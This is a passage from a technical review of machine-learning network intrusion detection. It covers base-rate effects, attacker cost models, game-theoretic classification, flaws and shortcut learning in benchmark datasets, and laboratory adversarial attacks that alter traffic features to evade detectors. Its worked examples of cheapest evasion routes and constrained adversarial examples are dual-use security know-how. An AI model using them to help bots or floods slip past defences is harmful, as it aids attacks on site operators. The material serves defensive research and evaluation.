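A flood pushes the base rate higher still. The server from the previous section fails at 100,000 requests per second. If a flood sends it 1,000,000 per second, a detector that catches 99% of the flood lets through 10,000, which the server can handle. A detector that catches 55% lets through 450,000, and the server fails. Precision is close to 100% in both cases. The operator needs to know how much traffic remains after filtering and how soon the filtering starts. Accuracy ignores time, but Iannacone and Bridges describe a method that corrects for this by dividing the traffic into time windows and giving detections in the earliest windows up to twice the weight of those in the last.

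Iannacone and Bridges also propose stating every cost in dollars, including staff time and the damage from attacks that get through. Suppose a wrongly blocked customer costs a shop $5. In the second row of the table, the 99 false positives cost $495. If the 4,500 missed requests came from a scraper and each did one cent of damage, the misses cost $45, and the shop should make its detector less strict. If they were login attempts with stolen passwords, at an average loss of $2, they cost $9,000, and the shop should make it stricter. These prices are invented, and Iannacone and Bridges concede that finding accurate ones is the main difficulty with their own model and earlier ones.

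### The attacker's problem

The fall from 99% to 55% was an assumption. Whether bots can bring it about depends on what else they could send. Let S be the set of all traffic that an attacker can actually produce, s(x) the detector's suspicion score for traffic x, and h(x) the harm that x does. An attacker who needs at least an amount H of harm looks for

x* = the x in S with the lowest s(x), subject to h(x) ≥ H

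The attacker can evade the detector if s(x*) is below its threshold. This doesn't depend on how well the detector does on recorded attacks. Attackers chose the recorded versions when they faced some other defence, or none, so a detector could flag every one of them while S still contained a harmful version that it lets through.

The set S distinguishes network traffic from images, where much of the research on fooling classifiers began. An attacker can change one pixel without changing the others, but packet counts, byte counts and durations depend on one another, and the altered traffic must still work as a connection. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that few studies of learned network detectors consider adversarial attacks, and attribute this partly to the difficulty of respecting such constraints. They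 still think that attackers have considerable freedom to reshape their traffic.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put the same problem in terms of cost. They define the minimal adversarial cost of a classifier c, where c(x) = 0 means that it lets x through and a(x) is what x costs the attacker:

MAC(c, a) = the lowest a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0

In a simple cost function, the attacker starts from the traffic he would most like to send and pays for each feature in proportion to how far he changes it. Suppose a detector gives a scraper two points for every request per minute and 30 points for a data-centre address, and blocks anything above 50 points. The scraper's operator wants to send 60 requests per minute from a data centre, which scores 150 and would be worth $60 a day to him. Each request per minute he gives up costs him $1 a day, and household addresses cost $20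 a day. He could stay in the data centre and slow down to 10 requests per minute, which costs $50 a day, or move to household addresses and slow down to 25, which costs $55. The minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost of evading the detector, is therefore $50, which leaves him $10 a day. If the price of household addresses falls to $10 a day, moving costs $45, so evasion becomes cheaper even though the detector hasn't changed.

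Lowd and Meek studied how an attacker could find the lowest-cost version that gets past a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. They assume that he can submit items and see whether they are blocked, and that he starts with one item that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. If the features are continuous quantities, he can get as close as he likes to the minimum cost, and the number of tries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are yes-or-no properties and every change costs the same, he can find a version that costs at most twice the minimum, even though working out which of those features matter may be computationally infeasible. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result to a wider family of classifiers, including detectors that accept anything within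 a fixed distance of a normal profile. Again, the attacker does not have to reconstruct the classifier's boundary.

Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts exactly two inputs. An attacker who knows only the less useful one can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. But no public website could define acceptable traffic so narrowly.

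The proofs don't specify the number of tries, which could be a few hundred or many millions. They also assume that the attacker knows the features and can produce any combination of values, which Lowd and Meek call an idealisation. On a website, each try is a request that may get an address blocked, and limiting tries per source will slow the attacker's search.

### Classification as a game

The defender can change the detector too. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, and it loses more for flagging an innocent item than for missing a malicious one. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes and loses something for each feature he changes. He therefore disguises an item only if some disguise that works would lose him less than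 he gains by getting the item through.

They tested the model on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. An ordinary filter that weighed the words in each message missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481 and still wrongly flagged two. Its accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 83.3% because about five in six of the messages were legitimate.

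Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each innocent-looking message, it calculates the probability that a spammer using his best strategy produced it from recognisable spam. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. These results are the best case for a defender who anticipates adaptation, because the filter was given the exact penalty for each change the spammer made, and the spammer assumed that he still faced the old filter.

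When both sides kept adapting, the game did not settle. In the scenario with added words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter came to treat the words the spammer had added as signs of spam, so he stopped using them. It then came to treat them as innocent again, and he went back to them. A traffic detector retrained only on recent attacks could have the same weakness, since it may unlearn a signal soon after attackers drop it. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for learning from changing data do not solve this, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

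A stable outcome would be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every disguise either takes the same effort or is impossible, but computing it requires knowing the probability of every item. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, also investigated whether an equilibrium is possible. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, modelled an attacker who must balance adapting to the classifier against pursuing his own goals. In many security games, the equilibrium requires the defender to choose at random among several policies, because an attacker can learn and exploit a fixed one. The attacker may still profit at equilibrium.

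### Recognising the known and finding the unlike

An anomaly detector does not have to anticipate an attacker's disguise, but it is hard to make one work. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) explains that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding things unlike it. An online shop's recommendation system matches a customer's purchases with similar items, and a spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything unlike them as suspicious, which works only if the examples cover nearly all normal traffic.

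Sommer and Paxson argue that normal traffic is too varied for that. Basic properties such as the amount of data or the mix of applications can vary enormously within a single network. A new kind of phone or a popular link produces traffic that the detector has not seen before, which may raise a false alarm. When attacks are rare, these false alarms far outnumber the true ones, as in Axelsson's office. An operator can loosen the threshold to get rid of them, but that makes it easier for attackers to disguise their traffic. Sommer and Paxson add that unusual traffic is not necessarily hostile, so somebody still has to work out what an alarm means. They thought that machine learning would be better at finding variations of known attacks than at finding new ones.

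They were less worried about deliberate evasion. They thought that exploiting the details of a learned detector takes considerable effort and skill, and that most attackers look for any vulnerable target and move on if an attack fails. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who scans the whole internet for weak machines. It is much less reasonable for a scraper who wants the prices of one particular shop, or for someone paid to take one particular site offline, because neither can switch to another target.

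### What staying under a limit costs

A detector can help even when the attacker evades it, because the disguise may make him less effective. The simplest case is a limit on the number of requests per second from one source. An attacker who stays under it gets every request through, but he needs

number of sources = requests per second / limit per source

If each source is limited to 10 requests per second, a flood of 1,000,000 requests per second needs 100,000 sources. A limit of 2 raises that to 500,000 but also blocks more legitimate users. For example, an office of 200 people may share one public address. If each person opens a page every 30 seconds, the address sends about seven requests per second, which is allowed under a limit of 10 but not under a limit of 2. A learned detector can reduce this trade-off by applying the strict limit only to visitors it flags as suspicious. The attacker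 then has to make each source look human, as well as keep it slow, to get the higher limit.

Imperfect detection also raises the attacker's cost per successful request. If a detector catches a share D of requests and each attempt costs c, a request that gets through costs c / (1 − D) on average. The attacker pays for an average of 100 attempts per success at a detection rate of 99%, and about 2.2 at 55%. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being caught. A bot operator who finds a disguise that always works pays for the search once and then only c per request.

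So evasion costs money, but the calculation doesn't show that it costs enough to deter every attacker. If an attacker rents sources at one cent each for the length of an attack, cutting the per-source limit from 10 to 2 raises the bill from $1,000 to $5,000. That might deter someone with a grudge against a games server, but not an extortionist who expects $50,000.

The argument is weaker still against an attacker with many cheap sources. If he controls a million hijacked household devices, each needs to send only one request per second, which neither limit would stop. A limit below one request per second would also block ordinary visitors, whose browsers often send dozens of requests to load a single page. The attacker pays almost nothing for each device because its owner pays for the electricity and connection, though he may lose devices whose owners or internet providers notice the traffic.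 He may also need fewer than a million requests per second if he can choose pages that take the server more work to produce.

Per-source limits matter even less to a scraper, who can work slowly. With 1,000 addresses that each fetch one page per minute, he can copy a million product pages in under 17 hours. Any per-source limit strict enough to stop him would also block ordinary customers. The defender would have to recognise that the thousand addresses are working together, or make renting them cost more than the copied prices are worth.

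## Benchmark tests with no attacker

Most published evidence for learned detectors comes from benchmark tests. Researchers take a public dataset of recorded traffic in which every flow is labeled, train a model on part of it, often 80%, and count the model's errors on the rest. No attacker reacts to the detector in these tests, and the scores are very high. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) cites several papers that report average precision and recall (another name for the detection rate) above 99% on a popular dataset from 2017, and reproduces those results.

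A score like that shows that the model recognises other traffic from the same recording. It is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a live network unless the recording resembles that network's traffic and the test data is new to the model. The best-known datasets meet neither condition well.

### How four datasets were made

Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, downloaded and compared 89 public datasets. The oldest date from 1998, when DARPA simulated the network of an Air Force base for nine weeks and ran 32 kinds of attack on it. KDD Cup 1999 condensed the recorded traffic into about 5.2 million records with 41 features each. It was the standard benchmark for years because it needed no further processing and there were few alternatives. NSL-KDD, published in 2009, is a cleaned version with about 149,000 records and no duplicates, but its attacks are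 still those of 1998.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded CIC-IDS2017 on a small test network over five eight-hour days. Scripts generated the ordinary traffic from profiles of user behaviour, and the researchers added floods, password guessing, scans and Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The program CICFlowMeter then grouped the packets into flows and computed about 80 features for each. The only attacks in the institute's CIC-DDoS2019 are 12 kinds of flood, also recorded on a small network and processed with CICFlowMeter. It has about 70 million flows from two recordings, a seven-hour one for training and an eight-hour one for testing.

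Researchers generated the traffic in all four datasets in order to record it. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that 71% of the 89 datasets contain only such emulated traffic as their normal class, and that 17% contain only traffic from networks in real use. Real traffic reveals what people do online, so its owners have to strip out addresses and content before sharing it. They also can't be sure that it is free of attacks.

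### Faults in the recordings

Dataset makers usually label flows by time and address, marking all traffic between the attacking machine and its victim during the attack as malicious. This can mislabel ordinary messages, which an infected machine also sends. Several audits cited by Goldschmidt and Chudá found wrong labels in popular datasets, including CIC-IDS2017. A model may learn these errors, and a better model would score lower for classifying the mislabeled flows correctly.

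The flow program, CICFlowMeter, has to decide where one connection ends and the next begins, and the audits found that it built some flows incorrectly. They also found duplicated packets, duplicated features and inconsistent timestamps. When other researchers repaired the program and ran it on the same packets, they got 2.1 million flows instead of 3.1 million. These audits examined the 2017 dataset and its 2018 successor. The flows in CIC-DDoS2019 come from the same program, so they probably contain similar errors.

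Scripts and traffic generators simulate normal traffic that is monotonous and easy to separate from anything else. The attacks can be unrealistic as well. Catillo and colleagues, cited by Goldschmidt and Chudá, showed that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets either would not have achieved their purpose or assumed implausible server settings. A detector that catches them may not have caught anything that would bring down a website.

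Finally, test data often overlap with training data. A model can correctly classify a record that appears in both by memorizing it, which is why the duplicates in KDD Cup 1999 mattered. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. One flood can produce thousands of almost identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in both sets. Many datasets have no fixed split, so two papers that report scores on the same dataset may have tested on different parts of it.

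### A single feature that separates the classes

These faults create opportunities for shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an accidental pattern that separates the classes in its training data but not in real traffic. For example, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained a small random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the destination port alone. This number identifies the service a connection is meant for, such as 443 for encrypted web pages. They balanced the classes so that guessing would be right half the time, and the model still reached 70% to 100% accuracy on ten datasets, including the CIC collection.

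The port helps distinguish attacks from normal traffic because the simulated users in a dataset visit a few services, while its attacks either scatter over many ports or all hit one. D'hooge and colleagues list more than two dozen published papers that kept the port or similar data as an input. Some researchers defend this by arguing that certain attacks target certain services. D'hooge and colleagues see some merit in the argument but point out that the datasets were not designed to balance attacks and normal use on each port.

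On a website, the port is nearly useless for detecting attacks because customers and attackers connect to the same one. The study has some evidence of this from a 2012 dataset, in which floods against web servers used the same ports as ordinary browsing. The port-only model got no more than 66% of those cases right, compared with 95% or more for password guessing. A detector that gets part of its score from the port would lose that part when protecting a website.

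Accuracy also depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. NSL-KDD records the name of the service instead of the port. A model given only this name was about 90% accurate on a random split but 75% accurate on the official test set, where some attacks target different services than in training.

### Turning a model into a small decision tree

A single-feature test can expose a shortcut that the researcher already suspects. Jacobs and colleagues built Trustee to find shortcuts that the researcher doesn't suspect. It approximates a trained model with a decision tree, which an expert can read as a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

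Trustee needs the model and, normally, its training data. It replaces the labels in the data with the model's predictions, so that it copies the model, including its mistakes. It then draws a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and trains a decision tree on most of it. Where the tree's predictions differ from the model's on the rest of the sample, Trustee adds those cases to the data again so that later trees train on more of them. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the model. This tree may have hundreds of branches, so Trustee keeps only the few that handle the most traffic, for example ten. It repeats the whole process about ten times and outputs the tree that agrees best with the others, which reduces the chance that the explanation depends on one unrepresentative sample.

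Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network for recognising VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel. Its developers had reported precision and recall of 99.9% or more. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session, but a decision tree with three checks on three bytes gave the same answer on every test case. The network had mostly learned to recognise two file formats. The recordings of ordinary traffic began with a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same data appeared at different byte positions. Byte 49, for example, held the protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a network card's address in the others.

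When the researchers altered the three bytes, the network's results did not change, because it had other shortcuts available. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 stayed at 0.955 and fell to 0.398, roughly the level of random guessing, only after the first 128 bytes were altered. So a decision tree can match a model on every case in a dataset and still leave out much of the information the model would use if the tree's top feature were unavailable. Removing that feature doesn't make the model sound.

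CIC-IDS2017 gave similar results. A random forest that detected Heartbleed with perfect scores relied on the size of the server's largest reply. Another strong clue was that the recorded attacks never closed their connections. The dataset contains very few Heartbleed flows, with as few as three in the test portion. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that still leaked data but closed the connection afterwards, and the model caught none.

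They also examined nPrintML, which treats each bit of a packet's headers as a separate feature, 4,480 per flow, and had an F1 of 0.999 on the same dataset. The tree showed that it relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. In the recording, the attacks came from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside, and the DDoS machine ran a different operating system from the one behind most other attacks, so the counter identified the machine that sent the traffic. After the researchers removed this field and other prominent ones, leaving only the bits of one optional header field, the retrained model still had an F1 of 0.990.

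### A neural network and a simple rule

Jacobs and colleagues also applied Trustee to Kitsune, the anomaly detector described earlier, using Kitsune's recording of traffic from household devices infected with the Mirai botnet. The tree's top two splits both used the number of recent packets. When they spread the infected devices' scanning over a longer period, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell to the level of normal traffic.

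If packet counts are enough, a much simpler detector should work on the same recording. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, tested this. They counted packets in ten-second windows and flagged any count outside the range

Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic. This is the ordinary textbook rule for outliers. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, it caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune's neural networks.

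The rule does so well because the attack is easy to spot in the recording. The packet rate jumps after 74 minutes, and the normal traffic seems to stop at the same moment. This recording therefore gives no reason to prefer Kitsune, the more complicated detector. Arp and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that the simple rule would catch Mirai in the wild, or that Kitsune fails on other attacks.

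### Testing on another network

Running a model on traffic from a different network is the most direct test of whether it has learned anything general. Jacobs and colleagues did this with nPrintML. They recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the edge of a university campus in California and used a conventional rule-based system's alerts to label it. They tested the model, still trained on CIC-IDS2017, on about 1,340 flows of each kind.

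| Kind of traffic on campus | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

The model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and labelled 19% of normal flows as attacks. At that rate, a site with a million legitimate flows a day would get about 194,000 false alarms. The model did find a few port scans, but it seems to have done so by accident. Most scans in the training data were a single packet, so the model had learned to detect scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scanners on campus sent one.

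The rule-based system that supplied the labels for this test may have raised false alarms or missed attacks, but such errors could hardly explain a fall from 0.999 to an average F1 of 0.282. The test does not show which difference caused the fall, because the network, the users and the attacks all changed at once. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that the models they examined are not representative of the field, because they could study only those whose developers had published both code and data.

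Researchers rarely test a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, partly because datasets describe traffic with different features. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that some datasets have 10 to 15 features per flow and others more than 100, so a model trained on one often can't run on another. Researchers have since converted four popular datasets to a common set of NetFlow features, so a model trained on one of these can run on the other three.

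Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran four existing detectors on a range of public datasets in *Expectations Versus Reality*. At least some of the detectors learned from the same dataset they were tested on, so the experiment shows how well a design works on different data, not whether a trained model transfers. No design did best on every dataset. A plain neural network came first on one recording of household devices, and a successor to Kitsune came first on another. A design's rank on one dataset therefore gives little indication of its rank on the next. Hesford and colleagues also cite Layeghy and colleagues, who found significant statistical differences between the normal traffic in three emulated datasets, including CIC-IDS2017, and traffic from two real networks.

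### An IoT benchmark with and without its shortcuts

Newer datasets have some of the same faults. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) audited a recent benchmark of 3.6 million flows from connected household and industrial devices. A single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one type of attack that works through other devices. A rule that flagged that machine's address would catch nearly all of these flows but would be useless outside this dataset. The benchmark's makers also recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so a flow's date indicated its attack type.

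Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different feature sets. They tested the models on whole recording sessions that they had kept out of the training data, and repeated each experiment with three random splits of the sessions. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attack and normal traffic, for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and for a simple linear model.

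| Features the model received | Number | LightGBM (%) | Linear model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All except timestamps | 75 | 88.4 ± 6.4 | 89.9 ± 6.4 |
| Device addresses removed | 69 | 88.1 ± 6.5 | 89.3 ± 6.5 |
| Ports and protocol fields also removed | 55 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |
| The same 55 plus timestamps | 61 | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |

The timestamps had by far the largest effect. With them, LightGBM could learn that flows from certain hours were probably attacks, which does not help detect future attacks. The linear model could not learn this because its score can only rise or fall steadily with time, and the attacks fell into scattered periods. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that LightGBM is a much better detector.

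Removing the addresses, ports and protocol fields did not lower the scores. LightGBM's rose by about four points, but results varied by six to eight points between runs, so this is not good evidence that removal helps. Detection also differed widely between attacks. From flow behaviour alone, LightGBM caught more than 99.9% of denial-of-service flows but only 36% of flows in which an attacker secretly relays other devices' traffic. For DNS beaconing, in which an infected device quietly contacts its controller through name lookups, recall fell from 28% with all 75 features to zero. Roy and Minu attribute the original 28% to the attacker's address, which is plausible, but the comparison also removed the ports and protocol fields.

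The usual random split inflated LightGBM's attack recall from about 80% to 94% when the addresses were missing, because flows from the same session appeared in both training and test data. But it also produced more false alarms, and macro-F1 stayed the same or fell in most cases.

The denial-of-service result is the most encouraging one here for a website owner, because the model used no identifying features and was tested on sessions it was not trained on. But all the floods came from the same test network, and nearly all the attack flows came from the same machine. The campus experiment suggests that results can change a lot outside such a network, although its model used header bits rather than flow statistics.

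### How common the problems are

Arp and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the leading security conferences of the previous ten years. The papers cover malware detection and other uses of machine learning in security, as well as network traffic. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. The reviewers gave the papers the benefit of the doubt.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers with the full fault |
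|---|---|---:|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests or discusses practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The figures hide errors such as false alarms | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns accidents of the data | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | No comparison with simpler methods | 20% |
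| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | The ground truth is wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameters | Settings depend on the test data | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The reading of results ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

Every paper had at least three of these problems, fully or partly. Counting partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The share for spurious correlations is probably too low, because reviewers could not judge whether they were present when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions.

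Arp and colleagues wrote to 135 authors of the 30 papers they had reviewed and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the papers. The respondents agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the problems. Those who replied may have been more sympathetic to the findings than those who didn't.

### Accidents that an attacker can change

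A detector that relies on accidental features of its training data is also easier to evade. Lowd and Meek rate each feature by how much changing it would hurt the attacker, and changing an accidental feature usually hurts him very little because his attack does not depend on it. A Heartbleed attack steals the same data whether or not the connection stays open afterwards, and a flood does the same harm from another operating system or address. An attacker can also evade the detector without knowing about it. nPrintML missed all the denial-of-service attempts on the California campus, although nobody there was trying to fool it.

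Attackers can't control some accidental patterns in a dataset, such as the port of the website they want to reach. Simple signals also aren't always accidental. Packet volume was a shortcut for Kitsune on the Mirai recording because an infected device can search for new victims slowly, but a flood depends on its total volume. The same feature can therefore be easy to change in one attack and hard to change in another.

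A benchmark score doesn't measure how hard a detector is to evade, because the dataset contains only attacks as they were originally run. Two detectors may both score 99%, one by reading the time-to-live field and the other by measuring the load on the server. An attacker who knew how the detectors worked would find only the second hard to evade.

### What benchmarks are good for

Researchers have good reasons to keep using benchmarks. Downloading a dataset costs far less than running a live trial and puts no customers at risk. Goldschmidt and Chudá argue that a fair comparison needs a dataset that stays the same, even though its traffic becomes less typical every year. Public data also made the criticism in this section possible. For example, Jacobs and colleagues could find the misaligned bytes in the VPN recordings because they had the files.

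Benchmark comparisons are often hard to repeat in practice. Goldschmidt and Chudá looked at 45 papers on network detection from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. Most used data that the researchers had collected for the study and usually did not share. The most popular public dataset, CIC-IDS2017, appeared in only 29% of the papers, and most of those used the original version with its known errors. Hesford and colleagues also had trouble running the code. Of the 15 systems they considered, eight failed with errors or ran out of memory.

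The other argument is that a benchmark can rule methods out, because a detector that fails on easy data is unlikely to succeed on difficult data. This holds when the failure is due to missing information. Roy and Minu found that none of their four models could recognise DNS beaconing from the behaviour of single flows, and a larger model would probably not help if a beacon looks like any other lookup. This result is a good reason to try detectors that analyse many flows together.

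The argument is much weaker when researchers use a benchmark to rank methods. LightGBM scored 99.3% with timestamps and 92.6% without, so a researcher who kept only the top scorer would have discarded the version without timestamps, which is the one that might work on next month's traffic. Wrong labels can also lower a sound detector's score. Simple baselines help guard against misleading rankings. If a classifier that uses only the port or a packet count does nearly as well as a new model, results on that dataset cannot show that the model is better.

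Roy and Minu recommend keeping whole recordings out of the training data, removing addresses and timestamps, repeating each test with different kinds of model and random divisions of the data, and reporting recall for every type of attack. These steps would take little effort and correct much of the inflation in test scores, but they would not make simulated customers behave like real ones.

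## Laboratory attacks that alter features or traffic

Some attackers evade a detector without knowing that it exists, as happened in the denial-of-service attempts on the California campus. To find out how much a deliberate attacker could achieve, researchers alter attack traffic that a detector catches and measure what share then gets through. That share ranges from under 1% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers allowed themselves to alter.

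### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. The term comes from image recognition. In 2013, researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network confidently mislabel a picture, and that the same change often caused errors in a second network. Altered attack traffic must still do harm, but it hardly matters whether a person could notice the change, since nobody looks at most packets.

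A detector works in two steps. An extractor E turns traffic t into a list of features, x = E(t), and a model gives those features a suspicion score s(x). If the detector flags everything that scores θ or more, two kinds of experiment are possible:

feature-space attack: find x′ with s(x′) < θ

traffic-space attack: find t′ that still works as an attack, with s(E(t′)) < θ

Feature-space attacks are much easier to run than attacks that alter traffic, because the researcher only has to edit numbers in a table. But feature extraction can't be reversed to turn the edited numbers back into traffic. Many different connections could produce a flow record with 40 packets and 20,000 bytes, while none could produce one with 40 packets and 100,000 bytes, because a packet normally holds at most 1,500 bytes.

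An attacker with full access to the model can find x′ quickly using the gradient, the list of slopes ∂s/∂xᵢ that show how fast the score changes with each feature. Suppose the score rises by 0.03 for each extra packet per second and falls by 0.001 for each extra second of duration. Sending ten fewer packets per second then lowers the score by 0.3, while adding ten seconds of duration lowers it by only 0.01, so the attacker starts with the packet rate. In a neural network the slopes differ from point to point, so the attacker has to recalculate them after each small step.

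### Editing the records

Early experiments on traffic detectors mostly edited features. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) tested three ways of altering malicious records without using the classifiers' gradients. The records came from two public datasets, NSL-KDD and the more recent UNSW-NB15, which an Australian laboratory generated. The first method, a genetic algorithm, repeatedly mixed and mutated altered copies of each record, favouring those that a panel of four classifiers scored as most normal. The second searched in a similar way by imitating a swarm of animals. The third was a generative model, a neural network that learned to produce altered records while another network learned to recognise them. The altered records were then tested on eleven classifiers, including the four on the panel.

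On the NSL-KDD dataset, the genetic algorithm got 99.95% of malicious records past a support vector machine and 92% past a decision tree. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many small trees, missed only 6% of the altered records. It had missed 32% of the same records before they were altered, so the changes made the attacks easier for that model to detect.

| Average share classified as normal, eleven classifiers | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
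|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered malicious records | 36.8% | 5.0% |
| Random changes | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Swarm search | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.9% | 73.7% |
| Generative model | 66.4% | 49.9% |

A figure above 90% describes the best pairing of method and classifier, and the average on NSL-KDD is less impressive given that 37% got through without any changes. The random changes did about as well as the more sophisticated methods, but the program tried 250 random variations of each record and kept the one with the best score.

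Alhajjar and colleagues let the attacker change only 29 of NSL-KDD's roughly 120 inputs, and only by increasing them, reasoning that a sender can always add packets but may not be able to leave any out. They produced no traffic, and nobody checked whether a real connection could yield the edited records.

### Why a record may match no possible traffic

Traffic features are often related by arithmetic. The average number of bytes per connection, for example, must equal the total divided by the number of connections, and must lie between the smallest and largest values. Attack algorithms designed for images ignore such rules. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) gives an example from a detector of malicious internet domains. A standard attack raised the number of connections to a domain from 15 to 233.56, all from one computer, but set the average per computer to 59.94. With only one computer,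 the average must equal the total.

Protocols also limit which records are possible. TCP and UDP are the two main protocols for carrying data between programs, and some services run only over TCP. A record that combines one of these services with UDP could not come from real traffic. Attackers also cannot control some features, such as how long a packet takes to reach the server and return. In the NSL-KDD dataset, certain features count other connections in the preceding two seconds. To change one of these features in a single record, an attacker would have to change his other connections, which would alter their records too.

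The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. A flood record changed to have the packet count of a visitor who sends few packets may describe traffic that could occur on a real network, but it would not bring down a server.

### Attacks that obey the rules

Researchers expected these limits to make traffic detectors harder to fool than image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 with an attacker who had full access to a neural network. A program first learned the rules from the training data, allowing a protocol and another feature to appear together only if they did so in at least one recorded flow. Whenever the attack changed a feature, the program corrected any others that broke the rules. For instance, if the attack changed a record's service from a UDP one to a TCP one, the program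 also changed the protocol and removed the values that only UDP uses.

The attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as similar attacks on pictures of handwritten digits and road signs. One NSL-KDD model required changes to only about four of its 123 inputs on average. Many altered records claimed to use a chat service called IRC, because nearly all the IRC records in the training data were normal, another accident of the recording. The rules allowed this change of service, even though a flood that moves from a website's port to a chat port no longer hits the website. Alhajjar and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the work for this and kept the service fixed in their own.

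Sheatsley and colleagues concede that it is hard to confirm that an altered attack still works, particularly with data as old as NSL-KDD. They instead froze features at random and attacked 317 records by changing the rest. The success rate began to fall only when the attacker controlled about 12 or fewer of the 41 original features, and it was still just under 50% with five. The model evidently had many weak points. But the features were chosen at random, whereas a flooder needs to change features without weakening the flood, which limits the choice.

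Chernikova and Oprea set a stricter limit, allowing the attacker only to add traffic. They used recordings from a Czech university network that include a botnet called Neris, and trained a neural network to recognise infected computers from one-minute summaries of their traffic. The network had an F1 of 0.97 on a recording not used in training. The attacker again had full access to the model. Whenever the attack added connections, it also updated the totals, minimums and maximums that depended on them. It succeeded against 99% of the infected computers' summaries, with at most 12 extra connections each. As the researchers allowed larger changes, the detector's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.12, meaning that it usually scored infected computers as less suspicious than healthy ones. The extra connections existed only as log entries, but an infected computer could easily open a dozen more.

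*FENCE* also compares three ways of attacking the same model with the same malicious-domain data, which helps to explain why later results look so different. The standard image-style attack fooled the model 98% of the time, but with impossible records. When Chernikova and Oprea ran that attack and corrected the records afterwards, only two of 412 (about 0.5%) still fooled the model. When they enforced the rules for valid records at every step of the search, 98.3% did.

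Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and then filtered out the impossible records. The filter rejected 80.3% of the records from the worst method. It checks only that yes-or-no features are 0 or 1, that each record has exactly one protocol, and that the service and connection status suit that protocol. It doesn't check whether the attack still does harm, so the true share of useless records is probably higher. The methods that changed every feature at once had the highest rejection rates, and the one that changed only a few features was the most practical.

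| Study and data | Attacker's access | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
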